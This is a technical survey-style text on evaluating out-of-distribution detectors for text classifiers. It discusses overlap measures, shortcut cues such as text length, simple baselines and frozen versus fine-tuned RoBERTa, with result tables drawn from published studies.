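**MAUVE** is a measure designed for comparing machine-written text with human text. It groups the embeddings from both datasets into clusters and records the share of each dataset in each cluster. This gives two distributions, $P$ and $Q$. It then compares both with every mixture $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$ and plots a curve through the points

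$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right)$$

MAUVE is the area under this curve, and a value of 1 means that the two distributions are identical. The constant $c$ is usually 5. With that setting, if 80% of each dataset falls into one shared cluster and the rest into a cluster with no texts from the other dataset, MAUVE is 0.50. It drops to 0.17 if the shared part is 60%, and to 0.004 if the datasets share no cluster. With $c=1$, MAUVE would be 0.50 for datasets that share no cluster, so results with different constants are not comparable. MAUVE also depends on the number of clusters, because differences between texts in the same cluster have no effect.

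All four measures also inherit the limits of the embedding, so with uncased BERT they cannot register capital letters.

### ID-OOD separability and circularity

Uppaal and colleagues used a measure designed for OOD detection. They found the average embedding of each ID class, and then measured how close each test text was to the nearest of these class centres. If $\theta(x)$ is the angle between a text's embedding and the nearest class centre, their ID-OOD separability is in effect

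$$\mathrm{Sep}=\overline{\theta(x)}_{\text{OOD}}-\overline{\theta(x)}_{\text{ID}}$$

If OOD texts are on average 45° from the nearest centre and ID texts 20°, separability is 25°. (The paper's formula uses cosines, which would make this value negative, but the published values are in degrees and positive.)

Separability is a circular measure when the detector under audit uses the same embedding. It is the average gap in a distance very similar to those that Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors use, so high separability and a high AUROC then summarize nearly the same numbers. If the embedding strongly reflects text length, a difference in length between the datasets can raise both, so their agreement does not rule out a shortcut. MMD, Fréchet distance and MAUVE have the same problem when they use the detector's embedding.

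Measured separability can depend heavily on the embedding model. For News Category split by class, separability was 0.1° with RoBERTa before fine-tuning, 12.2° after one epoch of fine-tuning on the ID training data with the usual classification loss, and 22.2° after ten epochs. The texts were the same each time, so the increase came from changes in the model.

Even in the detector's own embedding, separability doesn't reliably predict detection. With IMDB as the ID set and SST-2 as the OOD set, further training raised separability but made the distance-based detectors worse:

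| Passes through the IMDB training data | Separability | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, nearest neighbour | AUROC, maximum softmax probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.4° | 0.951 | 0.894 | 0.699 |
| 10 | 15.8° | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.781 |

One likely reason is that separability is a difference between averages, while AUROC also depends on how widely the scores scatter. The average gap can therefore grow even as the two datasets' scores overlap more. Mahalanobis distance, unlike the angle, also adjusts for the spread of the embeddings in each direction.

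An audit can avoid the circularity by using word-based measures or an embedding from an unrelated model. The unrelated embedding only partly solves the problem, because two language models trained on similar text may both respond to length and formatting.

The model's own embedding is the right choice when the aim is to predict how one model will behave, rather than to describe the datasets as an audit does. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data from the gap between training and test data in the model's embedding space.

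### Confusion log probability

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to measure how difficult a dataset pair is. They objected that a single AUROC for a whole pair hides the difference between OOD classes that resemble the ID classes and those that don't. They also rejected an earlier use of MMD on raw pixels, because pixel distances can identify only nearly identical images.

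Their measure, confusion log probability (CLP), requires labels for both datasets. They trained five image classifiers on the ID and OOD data together, with every class from both as a possible answer. They then showed the classifiers new OOD images and added up the probability assigned to the ID classes. If $c_k(x)$ is the average probability that the five classifiers give class $k$, then

$$\mathrm{CLP}=\log\left(\frac{1}{|D_{\text{OOD}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{OOD}}}\;\sum_{k\in \text{ID classes}} c_k(x)\right)$$

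With natural logarithms, CLP is −4.6 if the classifiers assign an average probability of 1% to the ID classes, and −11.5 if they assign 0.001%. A higher value means more confusion, so the pair is harder. The logarithm lets CLP distinguish between pairs that are easy to separate, whereas PAD would be close to 2 in both of these cases.

Winkens and colleagues computed CLP for each OOD class in three image pairs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. The percentages in the table were converted from the CLP values.

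| Pair (ID against OOD) | CLP, range over OOD classes | Probability assigned to ID classes | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, Winkens and colleagues' detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% | 0.775 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% | 0.882 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% | 0.991 | 0.995 |

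The easiest pair had by far the lowest CLP values. CLP also varied between classes within a pair. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, leopards had a CLP of −1.93, probably because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs, while oak trees had −5.34. A detector trained without the paper's method did worse than chance on leopards.

CLP also has drawbacks for auditing text pairs. Some standard OOD sets, such as Multi30K and WMT16, have no classes, so a researcher would have to treat each as a single class. More importantly, the classifiers train on both datasets and can use any cue that separates them. SST-2's spaced punctuation would lower CLP just as an unfamiliar subject would, so a low value shows that a pair is easy to separate but doesn't identify which cue makes it easy.

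### What the measures predict

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from research on domain shift, where a model trained on one kind of text does the same task on another. Researchers want to predict how much accuracy the model will lose. Kashyap and colleagues tested 12 measures on 130 combinations of training and test domains, using DistilBERT, a small language model. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, recognising names and classifying sentiment. The table shows how some of the measures correlate with performance loss. Vocabulary overlap has negative values because it measures similarity.

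| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JS divergence | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Term vocabulary overlap | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| Cosine distance between embeddings | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. The simple word-based measures did about as well as the more complex ones, while the widely used cosine distance was nearly useless on two tasks. Changing only the kernel raised MMD's correlation on names from 0.221 to 0.495. The highest correlations were for sentiment, but that task had only five domains and so at most 20 combinations. The 12 measures did not include Fréchet distance or MAUVE.

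Kashyap and colleagues also used silhouette scores to check whether each dataset formed a distinct group. These scores compare a text's distance from its own dataset with its distance from the nearest other dataset. A score of 1 means clear separation, and a negative score means the text is closer to the other dataset. Almost all the average scores were slightly negative, so many texts fit a different dataset at least as well as their own. Measuring overlap only for a dataset pair as a whole can hide such texts.

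Calderon and colleagues published a larger and less encouraging test. They argued that the usual measure of performance loss mixes two things. Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on B, while a model trained on B scores 80 on B. The source drop is 90 − 75 = 15 points, but 10 of those points arise because B is simply harder. The target drop, 80 − 75 = 5 points, compares the model with one trained for the domain on which both are tested. The next table gives rank correlations between JS divergence and both drops for models trained on each task. (A rank correlation compares orderings only, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones.)

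| Task | Average JS divergence | Average drop, points | Correlation with source drop | Correlation with target drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment | 0.23 | 3.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Sentiment about specific aspects | 0.27 | 22.99 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Writing titles | 0.18 | 1.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Writing questions | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Logical inference | 0.32 | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Summarisation | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
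| Answering questions | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

JS divergence predicted the target drop fairly well for the two sentiment tasks and poorly for most others. The difference in difficulty between domains predicted the source drop much better on most tasks, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.98. For large language models given only a few examples in the prompt, no correlation between JS divergence and either drop exceeded 0.26. The inference task had the highest average divergence but only a small drop, presumably because a change of subject or genre has little effect on whether one sentence follows from another.

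### Does overlap predict OOD detection scores for text?

None of these studies relates an overlap measure to OOD detection scores across a range of text pairs. Kashyap and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues studied accuracy, Winkens and colleagues used images, and Uppaal and colleagues tracked separability during training, but for only three text pairs.

A drop in a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how easily out-of-distribution text can be detected. With SST-2 as the in-distribution set, Yelp reviews were easy to detect by perplexity, but Arora and colleagues' sentiment classifier lost no accuracy on them. A large difference in vocabulary can therefore make texts easy to detect without making the task harder.

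*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* comes closest to a direct comparison. It gives the AUROC of the word-count classifier, which measures how separable a pair is, beside those of two detectors. Over the 12 sentiment and inference pairs, the rank correlation of the word-count AUROC works out at 0.46 with the AUROC of perplexity and 0.29 with that of the maximum softmax probability. With 12 independent pairs, a correlation would need to be about 0.59 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. These pairs aren't independent, since each combination of datasets appears in both directions. The word-count AUROCs are also all between 0.967 and 1.000, so tiny differences determine their order.

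The individual results reveal a further difficulty:

| Datasets | Word counts, AUROC in each direction | Perplexity, first as ID | Perplexity, second as ID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.757 |
| SNLI and RTE | 0.998 / 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.812 |
| Yelp and IMDB | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.779 |

Perplexity was much better at detecting MNLI texts with SNLI as the ID set than at detecting SNLI texts with MNLI as the ID set. This is probably because SNLI's premises are all photo captions, so a model trained on them assigns low probability to most other writing, while MNLI covers many genres, so a model trained on it can predict simple captions quite well. The Jaccard index, JS divergence, PAD, MMD, Fréchet distance and MAUVE have the same value whichever dataset is the ID set, so none of them could predict this difference. Term vocabulary overlap and CLP depend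 on which dataset is the ID set, so they are better candidates for predicting it.

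## What does a simple baseline's success prove about a detector?

A bag-of-words classifier separates IMDB from Yelp with an AUROC of 1.000. This doesn't prove that a detector's AUROC on the pair is inflated unless the detector responds to the same differences. The classifier trained on texts from both datasets, so it could search thousands of words for ones that distinguish them. A detector trains only on ID texts, and its designer has to choose how it scores texts before seeing any OOD examples.

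Suppose, as an idealised case, that every text has 1,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the ID set. In the OOD set, one feature has a mean of 4 and the rest are unchanged. A supervised classifier trained on examples from both sets learns to use that feature and has an AUROC of 0.998. A Mahalanobis score is fitted only to ID texts, which don't show which feature will change, so it adds up the squared deviations of all 1,000. The average score is 1,000 for ID texts and 1,016 for OOD texts, but the standard deviation within each set is about 45, so the AUROC is only 0.60.

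### When the audit and the detector disagree

The perplexity score in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* had an AUROC of only 0.779 when distinguishing Yelp reviews from IMDB reviews. At the threshold that caught 95% of the Yelp reviews, it also flagged 70% of the IMDB reviews, while the word-count classifier flagged no IMDB reviews.

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, applied eight detectors to the same pair. All eight used the same RoBERTa sentiment classifiers, so they had access to the same cues, but their AUROCs varied widely. The two best were ViM (0.984), which combines a text's embedding with the classifier's outputs, and nearest-neighbour distance (0.975). The worst was KL-matching (0.320), which compares a text's label probabilities with the typical pattern for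 each class. The shortcut might explain the two high scores, but KL-matching scored below chance (0.5), so it had no success for the shortcut to explain.

A detector's use of a cue can also depend on the size of the model. When Arora and colleagues replaced their RoBERTa classifier with a larger version, the larger model's maximum softmax probability did much better on IMDB against Yelp, and about as well as perplexity. They suggested that the larger model had learned some background features.

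The widest gaps come from the challenge sets, which other researchers wrote to expose weaknesses in inference models. In one, the hypothesis repeats the premise but replaces a word with its opposite. With MNLI as the ID set, the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.973 on these items and perplexity had 0.045. The repetition lowers perplexity, as it does with the repeated phrase "and true is true".

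On News Category split by class, however, the maximum softmax probability beat the word-count classifier by 0.789 to 0.720. The word-count classifier learns from only a share of the test texts, while RoBERTa was pretrained on large amounts of text and also learned from the News Category labels. An audit result is therefore not an upper limit on detector performance, and subtracting it from a detector's AUROC doesn't give the part that is due to meaning.

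### A similar dispute about logical inference

Researchers who study natural language inference have argued about a similar question. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can often guess the right label in SNLI, even though the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Many took this as evidence that models trained on both sentences also ignore the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On SNLI, a RoBERTa model was 70% accurate with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both the premise and the hypothesis. They then took items that a simple baseline had answered correctly and rewrote the context (in SNLI, the premise) so that the right answer changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding an ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox through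 a green field, and the new one has her riding it across the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old answer, which is now wrong. The full model was at least 75% accurate on every kind of edit except "neutral" to "entailment", where it was 42% accurate. A bag-of-words model that saw the full items was only 16% accurate on the edited SNLI items.

Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that successful partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs" because they show that a model might be ignoring the context but can't prove that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and datasets, and found that models given the full input may still rely on partial-input shortcuts, depending on the task and dataset.

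A simple baseline's success is even weaker evidence that a model uses the shortcut when the model is an OOD detector. An inference model trains on the same labelled items as the hypothesis-only baseline, so its training rewards it for using the shortcut. A typical detector is not trained to separate the ID set from a particular OOD set. Its score may still correlate with the shortcut by accident, as summed log-likelihood does with length, but showing this requires testing the score itself.

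### Baselines that see only ID texts

A one-class baseline, such as how far a text's length is from the ID average, is a fairer comparison because, like the detector, it uses no OOD examples.

Another is a unigram language model, which gives each word a fixed probability based on its frequency in the ID texts. If the ID texts contain $N$ words in total, $V$ is the vocabulary size including a slot for unknown words, and $c(w)$ is the count of word $w$, the anomaly score of a text with $T$ words is

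$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{c(x_t)+1}{N+V}$$

Adding 1 to every count prevents a single unknown word from making the score infinite. Suppose $N$ is 10,000 and $V$ is 1,000, and the ID texts contain "the" 549 times, "movie" 99 times and "food" never. Then "the movie" scores 3.85 and "the food" scores 6.15. The score is the log perplexity of a model that ignores context, so comparing it with a full language model's score shows how much the context contributes.

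A third baseline applies an ordinary anomaly score to word-frequency vectors, usually TF-IDF. TF-IDF multiplies a word's count in a text by the logarithm of the number of ID texts divided by the number that contain the word. A word found in every text gets a weight of zero, and one found in 100 of 1,000 texts gets 2.30 per occurrence. *TAD-Bench* (2025) notes that TF-IDF can't capture semantic relationships between words, and this makes it suitable for a baseline that is supposed to lack them. The anomaly score can be the distance to the $k$-th nearest ID text or the output of a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which *Text-ADBench* (2025) describes as finding the boundary that separates the ID data from the origin by the widest margin.

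When TF-IDF software builds its vocabulary from the ID texts, it usually drops any word that doesn't appear in them. If the ID texts are film reviews, for example, it may ignore "motorcycle" in a newsgroup post. Such words are the strongest evidence that the post is unfamiliar, so a baseline that also measures the share of unknown words would be harder to beat.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested a baseline of this kind in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. They reduced TF-IDF vectors to 100 dimensions and fitted a one-class SVM to ID texts only. In one test, the ID set was SST and the OOD set combined 500 texts each from 20 Newsgroups, Multi30K, RTE and SNLI. The other test used the ordinary and out-of-scope requests in CLINC150. The table compares the baseline with the same SVM on features from language models.

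| Features | AUROC, SST against four datasets | AUROC, CLINC150 |
|---|---:|---:|
| TF-IDF | 0.780 | 0.585 |
| BERT, largest value across layers | 0.672 | 0.630 |
| RoBERTa, largest value across layers | 0.932 | 0.549 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance at each layer | 0.998 | 0.786 |

A one-class baseline can evidently leave much more room for improvement than a supervised audit does. The best RoBERTa detector did far better than word frequencies on SST, so word frequencies as this baseline uses them can't account for the detector's score, but length, punctuation and tokenisation still could. Capital letters may not have been available as a cue, since the sample texts in the paper are all in lower case, even those from RTE and SNLI. The BERT features, however, did worse than TF-IDF on SST, even though the datasets plainly differ.

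On CLINC150, the TF-IDF baseline accepted an out-of-scope question about who sells a brand of paper plates, because the training requests include one about buying paper plates. It correctly rejected an out-of-scope question about solving algebraic equations. A detector based on a single BERT layer accepted that question, apparently misled by a surface pattern, since many training requests also begin with "can you tell me how to".

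If a one-class baseline matches a detector on a dataset pair, that pair provides no evidence that the detector's added complexity helps. The baseline and the detector may flag texts for different reasons, so a tie doesn't show which cue the detector uses.

### Bag-of-words classifiers as detectors

A researcher can train a bag-of-words classifier on the ID task, rather than to separate the two datasets, and use its confidence as a detection score. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in their 2020 paper, with a sentiment classifier trained on SST-2. The table gives its AUROC and FAR95, with RoBERTa's results for comparison.

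| OOD set | Bag of words, AUROC | Bag of words, FAR95 | RoBERTa, AUROC | RoBERTa, FAR95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Multi30K | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| RTE | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| WMT16 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

The worst result is on 20 Newsgroups, which even a word counter should separate from SST-2. The classifier was usually more confident about the sentiment of a newsgroup post than of a film-review sentence. Length may be part of the reason, because a classifier that adds up a weight for each word tends to get a total further from zero on a long text, which makes it more confident. But a model that averaged word vectors instead also had an AUROC of only 0.19, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

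Bag-of-words confidence works much better when the ID classes are intents. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) reports that this method had an AUROC of 0.915 on CLINC150 and 0.942 on ROSTD, another set of requests to a digital assistant. On CLINC150, it slightly outperformed the confidence of an LSTM, an older kind of neural network (0.909), but RoBERTa with a Mahalanobis score was clearly ahead of both, at 0.984. A request about an unknown intent often lacks the words that point to any known one, which lowers the classifier's confidence, whereas sentiment words can occur in a text on any subject.

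The TF-IDF baseline also used word frequencies and was tested on the same numbers of requests, but its AUROC on CLINC150 was only 0.585. The main difference is that Podolskiy and colleagues trained their classifier on the labels for the 150 intents, while Xu and colleagues discarded those labels. A fair baseline should match the detector in whether it uses OOD data and whether it uses ID labels, the two criteria by which Podolskiy and colleagues sort detection methods.

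### Features that separate the sets but rank them backward

Saghir compared two ways of using the nine features behind the trajectory radius on the same texts. On length-matched tweets from HateSpeech, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance from the ID average had 0.444. On ToxicChat the figures were 0.656 and 0.457. The features contained some information about which texts were hateful or toxic, but the distance score tended to rank those texts as more normal than the rest. These features describe a language model's internal states rather than the surface of a text, but the same problem can arise with any features.

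A classifier can separate ID and OOD texts perfectly even when a distance-based detector fails completely. For example, four ID texts might have two features each, at (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and two OOD texts might be at (1.2, −0.1) and (1.2, 0.1). A classifier can separate the sets by the first feature, since only the OOD texts exceed 1. But every ID text is 1.41 from the ID average of (0, 0), while the OOD texts are only 1.20 from it. A detector that treats texts farther from the average as more likely to be OOD therefore has an AUROC of 0.

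The average squared distance of a group of texts from the ID average $\mu$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[q] = (\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{tr}(PC)$$

Here $\nu$ is the group's own centre, $C$ is its covariance and $P$ is approximately the inverse of the ID covariance. In the example, the average distance is 0 + 2 = 2 for the ID texts and 1.44 + 0.01 = 1.45 for the OOD texts. The OOD centre is further away, but the OOD texts are so tightly clustered that their average distance is smaller. Saghir found the same pattern in HateSpeech, where the first part was 0.38 higher for the hateful tweets and the second was 2.08 lower.

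To test this explanation, Saghir moved the OOD points towards or away from their own centre until they were as spread out as the ID points. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on Spam, where the OOD texts had been more spread out than the ID texts. The adjustment requires labels and changes points rather than texts, so it can't be used to correct a real detector.

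The rankings are not always backward. Across ten other collections that Saghir examined, the distance score was clearly better than chance on five and showed no clear effect on the rest. But it was backward again in a test on ironic tweets, with an AUROC of 0.435 compared with 0.614 for a labelled classifier. Saghir had fixed the features and the score's direction before that test.

Changing the sign of a backward score can correct it on one dataset and make it backward on another, because reversing a score turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$. For the bag-of-words sentiment classifier, this would raise the AUROC on 20 Newsgroups from 0.17 to 0.83 but lower it on Multi30K from 0.77 to 0.23. Whoever deploys the detector has to choose one direction without knowing which kind of text will arrive.

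A researcher who picks the better direction for each test set is therefore measuring separability, as a supervised audit does. The resulting AUROC can never be below 0.5, so even a worthless score tends to look slightly useful. With 50 texts from each set, a worthless score would average about 0.55. Choosing the direction on separate validation texts avoids this bias, but it requires labelled anomalies, so the method is no longer one-class. When Saghir did this, two of the four tasks needed the reverse direction, and the average AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.625.

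### When the baseline fails

A baseline's failure doesn't prove that two datasets are free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) examined SNLI items that hypothesis-only models get wrong, which researchers had regarded as hard. A model given the hypothesis and one word of the premise solved 15% of them. Similarly, two text datasets may pass a length audit and a word-count audit but still differ in a combination of cues that neither audit can detect.

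Baran and colleagues built a test in which these simple baselines should fail even though the two sets are obviously different. They trained topic classifiers on seven News Category classes, then pooled all the words within each class and redistributed them at random into texts of the original lengths, about ten words on average. This mixes words from different texts but leaves each word's total count in the class unchanged, so no set of word weights can give the two sets different average scores. A bag-of-words audit should therefore have an AUROC near 0.5.

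The eight detectors had AUROCs between 0.506 and 0.676 with the original texts as ID and the shuffled texts as OOD. Baran and colleagues concluded that language models still tend to behave like bag-of-words models in text classification. The result shows that these detectors are fairly insensitive to word order and to whether the words of a headline belong together. This is consistent with the suspicion that they rely on vocabulary when they do well elsewhere.

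But the shuffled texts are unnatural and don't introduce a new subject. Shuffled words from political headlines still indicate politics, so a topic classifier can reasonably give a confident prediction. A detector could fail this test and still flag a coherent article on an unfamiliar subject. All eight detectors also used the outputs, gradients or embeddings of a topic classifier. Perplexity, which depends on word order, was not among them and would probably have done much better.

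### The case for easy pairs

Pairs with large surface differences resemble some of the inputs that deployed systems receive. Xu and colleagues note that these systems face uncontrolled and sometimes malicious inputs. Baran and colleagues describe a document-processing service that passes unfamiliar documents to a person, and note that some inputs may have nothing to do with the system's task. A detector that stops such inputs is useful, whatever cue it uses. In Baran and colleagues' tests, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.996 on texts in languages other than English, and an operator would have little reason to object if it did so by recognising unusual letter sequences.

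Arora and colleagues consider inputs meant for another task rare, but their frequency surely varies between systems, and none of these papers measures it.

Easy pairs are also a good minimum test. DICE, a detector that discards some of the classifier's weights, had an AUROC of 0.268 on Yelp against IMDB in Baran and colleagues' tests. A detector that ranks such different texts backward is not ready for use, even if it does well on harder pairs.

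Passing the test is much less informative. If a length check or a language identifier catches the same texts as the neural detector, the operator can run that check first with very little compute, and the detector is useful only for the texts the check doesn't flag.

Easy pairs are also poorly suited to ranking good detectors. The next table shows four of Baran and colleagues' detectors with the seven News Category classes as the ID set. The ± values are standard deviations over five training runs. The energy score uses the classifier's outputs before they are converted to probabilities.

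| Detector | AUROC, other News Category classes | AUROC, IMDB reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.801 ± 0.002 | 0.998 ± 0.001 |
| ViM | 0.799 ± 0.002 | 0.906 ± 0.031 |
| Energy | 0.776 ± 0.004 | 0.996 ± 0.005 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.742 ± 0.003 | 0.966 ± 0.031 |

On the other News Category classes, nearest-neighbour distance leads the energy score by 0.025, about six times the larger standard deviation. On IMDB it leads by 0.002, which is less than the variation between runs. ViM drops from second place among all eight detectors to seventh. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM has trouble when a model trained on short texts is given long ones, and the average IMDB review is 23 times as long as the average News Category text. The ranking on IMDB may therefore depend more on how the methods respond to length than on how well they recognise new subjects.

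The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC of 0.998 is good evidence that it can keep film reviews out of a news classifier, but not that it can recognise unfamiliar topics in general. Its AUROC was only 0.801 when the unfamiliar texts were also HuffPost news items.

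## How do detector scores change when both sets come from the same source?

Baran and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector was much worse at detecting unfamiliar classes of news than at detecting film reviews, and other studies have found similar drops. Scores may fall because a same-source pair has fewer surface differences that a detector can use as shortcuts. Two classes of news are also closer in topic than news and film reviews are, which would make the task harder even for a detector that had never used a shortcut.

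### Frozen and fine-tuned RoBERTa

Until 2023, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on the ID set before using it as a detector. Uppaal and colleagues tested whether this step was necessary. They used the base version of RoBERTa, with about 125 million parameters, and took the vector of the start token as each text's embedding. They compared the frozen model, which has had no training on the ID set, with three fine-tuned versions:

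- Standard fine-tuning trains the model to predict the ID labels.
- Task-adaptive pretraining first trains it to fill in missing words in the ID texts, and then to predict the labels.
- Supervised contrastive learning adds a second objective, which pulls together the embeddings of texts with the same label and pushes the others apart.

The table gives AUROCs for the frozen model and for standard fine-tuning with ten passes through the training data.

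| ID against OOD | Frozen, nearest neighbour | Frozen, Mahalanobis | Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 Newsgroups against SST-2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.981 |
| 20 Newsgroups against MNLI | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| 20 Newsgroups against RTE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| 20 Newsgroups against Multi30K | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
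| 20 Newsgroups against News Category | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.957 |
| 20 Newsgroups against CLINC150 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.964 |
| 20 Newsgroups against IMDB | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.961 |
| IMDB against SST-2 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.865 | 0.893 |
| News Category, split by class | 0.816 | 0.550 | 0.924 | 0.887 |

(For News Category split by class, the paper's main table repeats the contrastive results in the row for standard fine-tuning, apparently by mistake. The figures here come from its pass-by-pass results.)

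On the first six pairs, the frozen model had an FPR95 of 0 with both scores, while the best fine-tuned version accepted 24.8% of the RTE texts. The 20 Newsgroups results would therefore favour the frozen model, but it was the worst at recognising new classes of news. On News Category split by class, its FPR95 was 0.845 with nearest-neighbour distance and 0.939 with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.489 and 0.479 after fine-tuning.

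The geometry of the embeddings helps explain the reversal. In the frozen model, the centres of the News Category classes were on average 3.1° apart, while a typical item lay 9.2° from the centre of its own class. The classes therefore overlapped in a single cluster, and items from unfamiliar classes fell inside it. The newsgroup posts also formed a single tight cluster, but texts from other datasets fell outside it. Fine-tuning moved the News Category centres almost 90° apart, which left room between them for unfamiliar classes.

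On News Category, one pass through the training data raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 0.816 to 0.927, and nine more passes barely changed it. On 20 Newsgroups against RTE, longer training lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC with task-adaptive pretraining, from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten.

Uppaal and colleagues used only one same-source pair and ran most tests once. They repeated the tests on two of the 20 Newsgroups pairs, with three runs each, and got the same averages. They did not repeat the News Category test.

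Length can't explain all of the high scores. On 20 Newsgroups against IMDB, where the average lengths are similar, the frozen model still had AUROCs of 0.988 and 0.990. Its input was also limited to 256 tokens per text, so many posts and reviews were cut to the same length. Subject, vocabulary and layout must account for most of the result.

A detector can also get a perfect score when the two datasets have overlapping subjects. 20 Newsgroups has groups for baseball, space and computers, and News Category has classes for sport, science and technology, but the frozen model still separated the two datasets completely. Length could have contributed, since the posts are about ten times as long as the news items.

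### A trade-off between detecting new sources and new classes

*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests the same contrast on eight pairs. Four pairs involve background shift, which the paper calls non-semantic shift, such as from film-review sentences to full reviews, or from tweets to Wikipedia comments (the Jigsaw dataset) in toxicity detection. The other four involve semantic shift, with new classes of news or new kinds of request to a digital assistant. The table gives the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance with RoBERTa, averaged over five runs.

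| ID against OOD | Mean length, ID and OOD | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 against IMDB | 19 and 230 | 1.000 | 0.720 |
| IMDB against SST-2 | 230 and 19 | 0.983 | 0.861 |
| Twitter against Jigsaw | 17 and 68 | 0.928 | 0.749 |
| Jigsaw against Twitter | 68 and 17 | 0.795 | 0.573 |
| ROSTD, new intents | 7 and 7 | 0.969 | 0.997 |
| CLINC150, new intents | 8 and 9 | 0.828 | 0.975 |
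| AG News, new classes | 23 and 21 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| News Category, new classes | 30 and 29 | 0.659 | 0.848 |

Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC on all four pairs with a new source, from an average of 0.927 to 0.726, and raised it on all four pairs with new classes, from an average of 0.787 to 0.895.

Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning erases general linguistic features that the frozen model had learned. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, they repeatedly trained probes to predict sentence length and detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The probes became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, and the AUROC against IMDB also fell.

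Many other features change during fine-tuning, so this correlation doesn't prove that the detector relied on length. A further experiment supports the general explanation. The researchers tried three ways of preserving the pretrained features during fine-tuning. The most effective was to train only the final classification layer first, then the whole model. With Mahalanobis distance, this lowered the average FPR95 on new sources from 0.81 to 0.60, but raised it on new classes from 0.34 to 0.42. Features that help detect one kind of change seem to make the other harder to detect.

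If that is right, the frozen model did so well on the standard pairs partly because it retained information about length and style. The 20 Newsgroups pairs fit this pattern. When the OOD sets were datasets for other tasks, Chen, Yang and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 0.0001 for the frozen model and 0.16 for the fine-tuned one, and concluded that the shift in these pairs is mainly non-semantic. By this measure, 20 Newsgroups against SST-2 is more like a change of source than a new topic.

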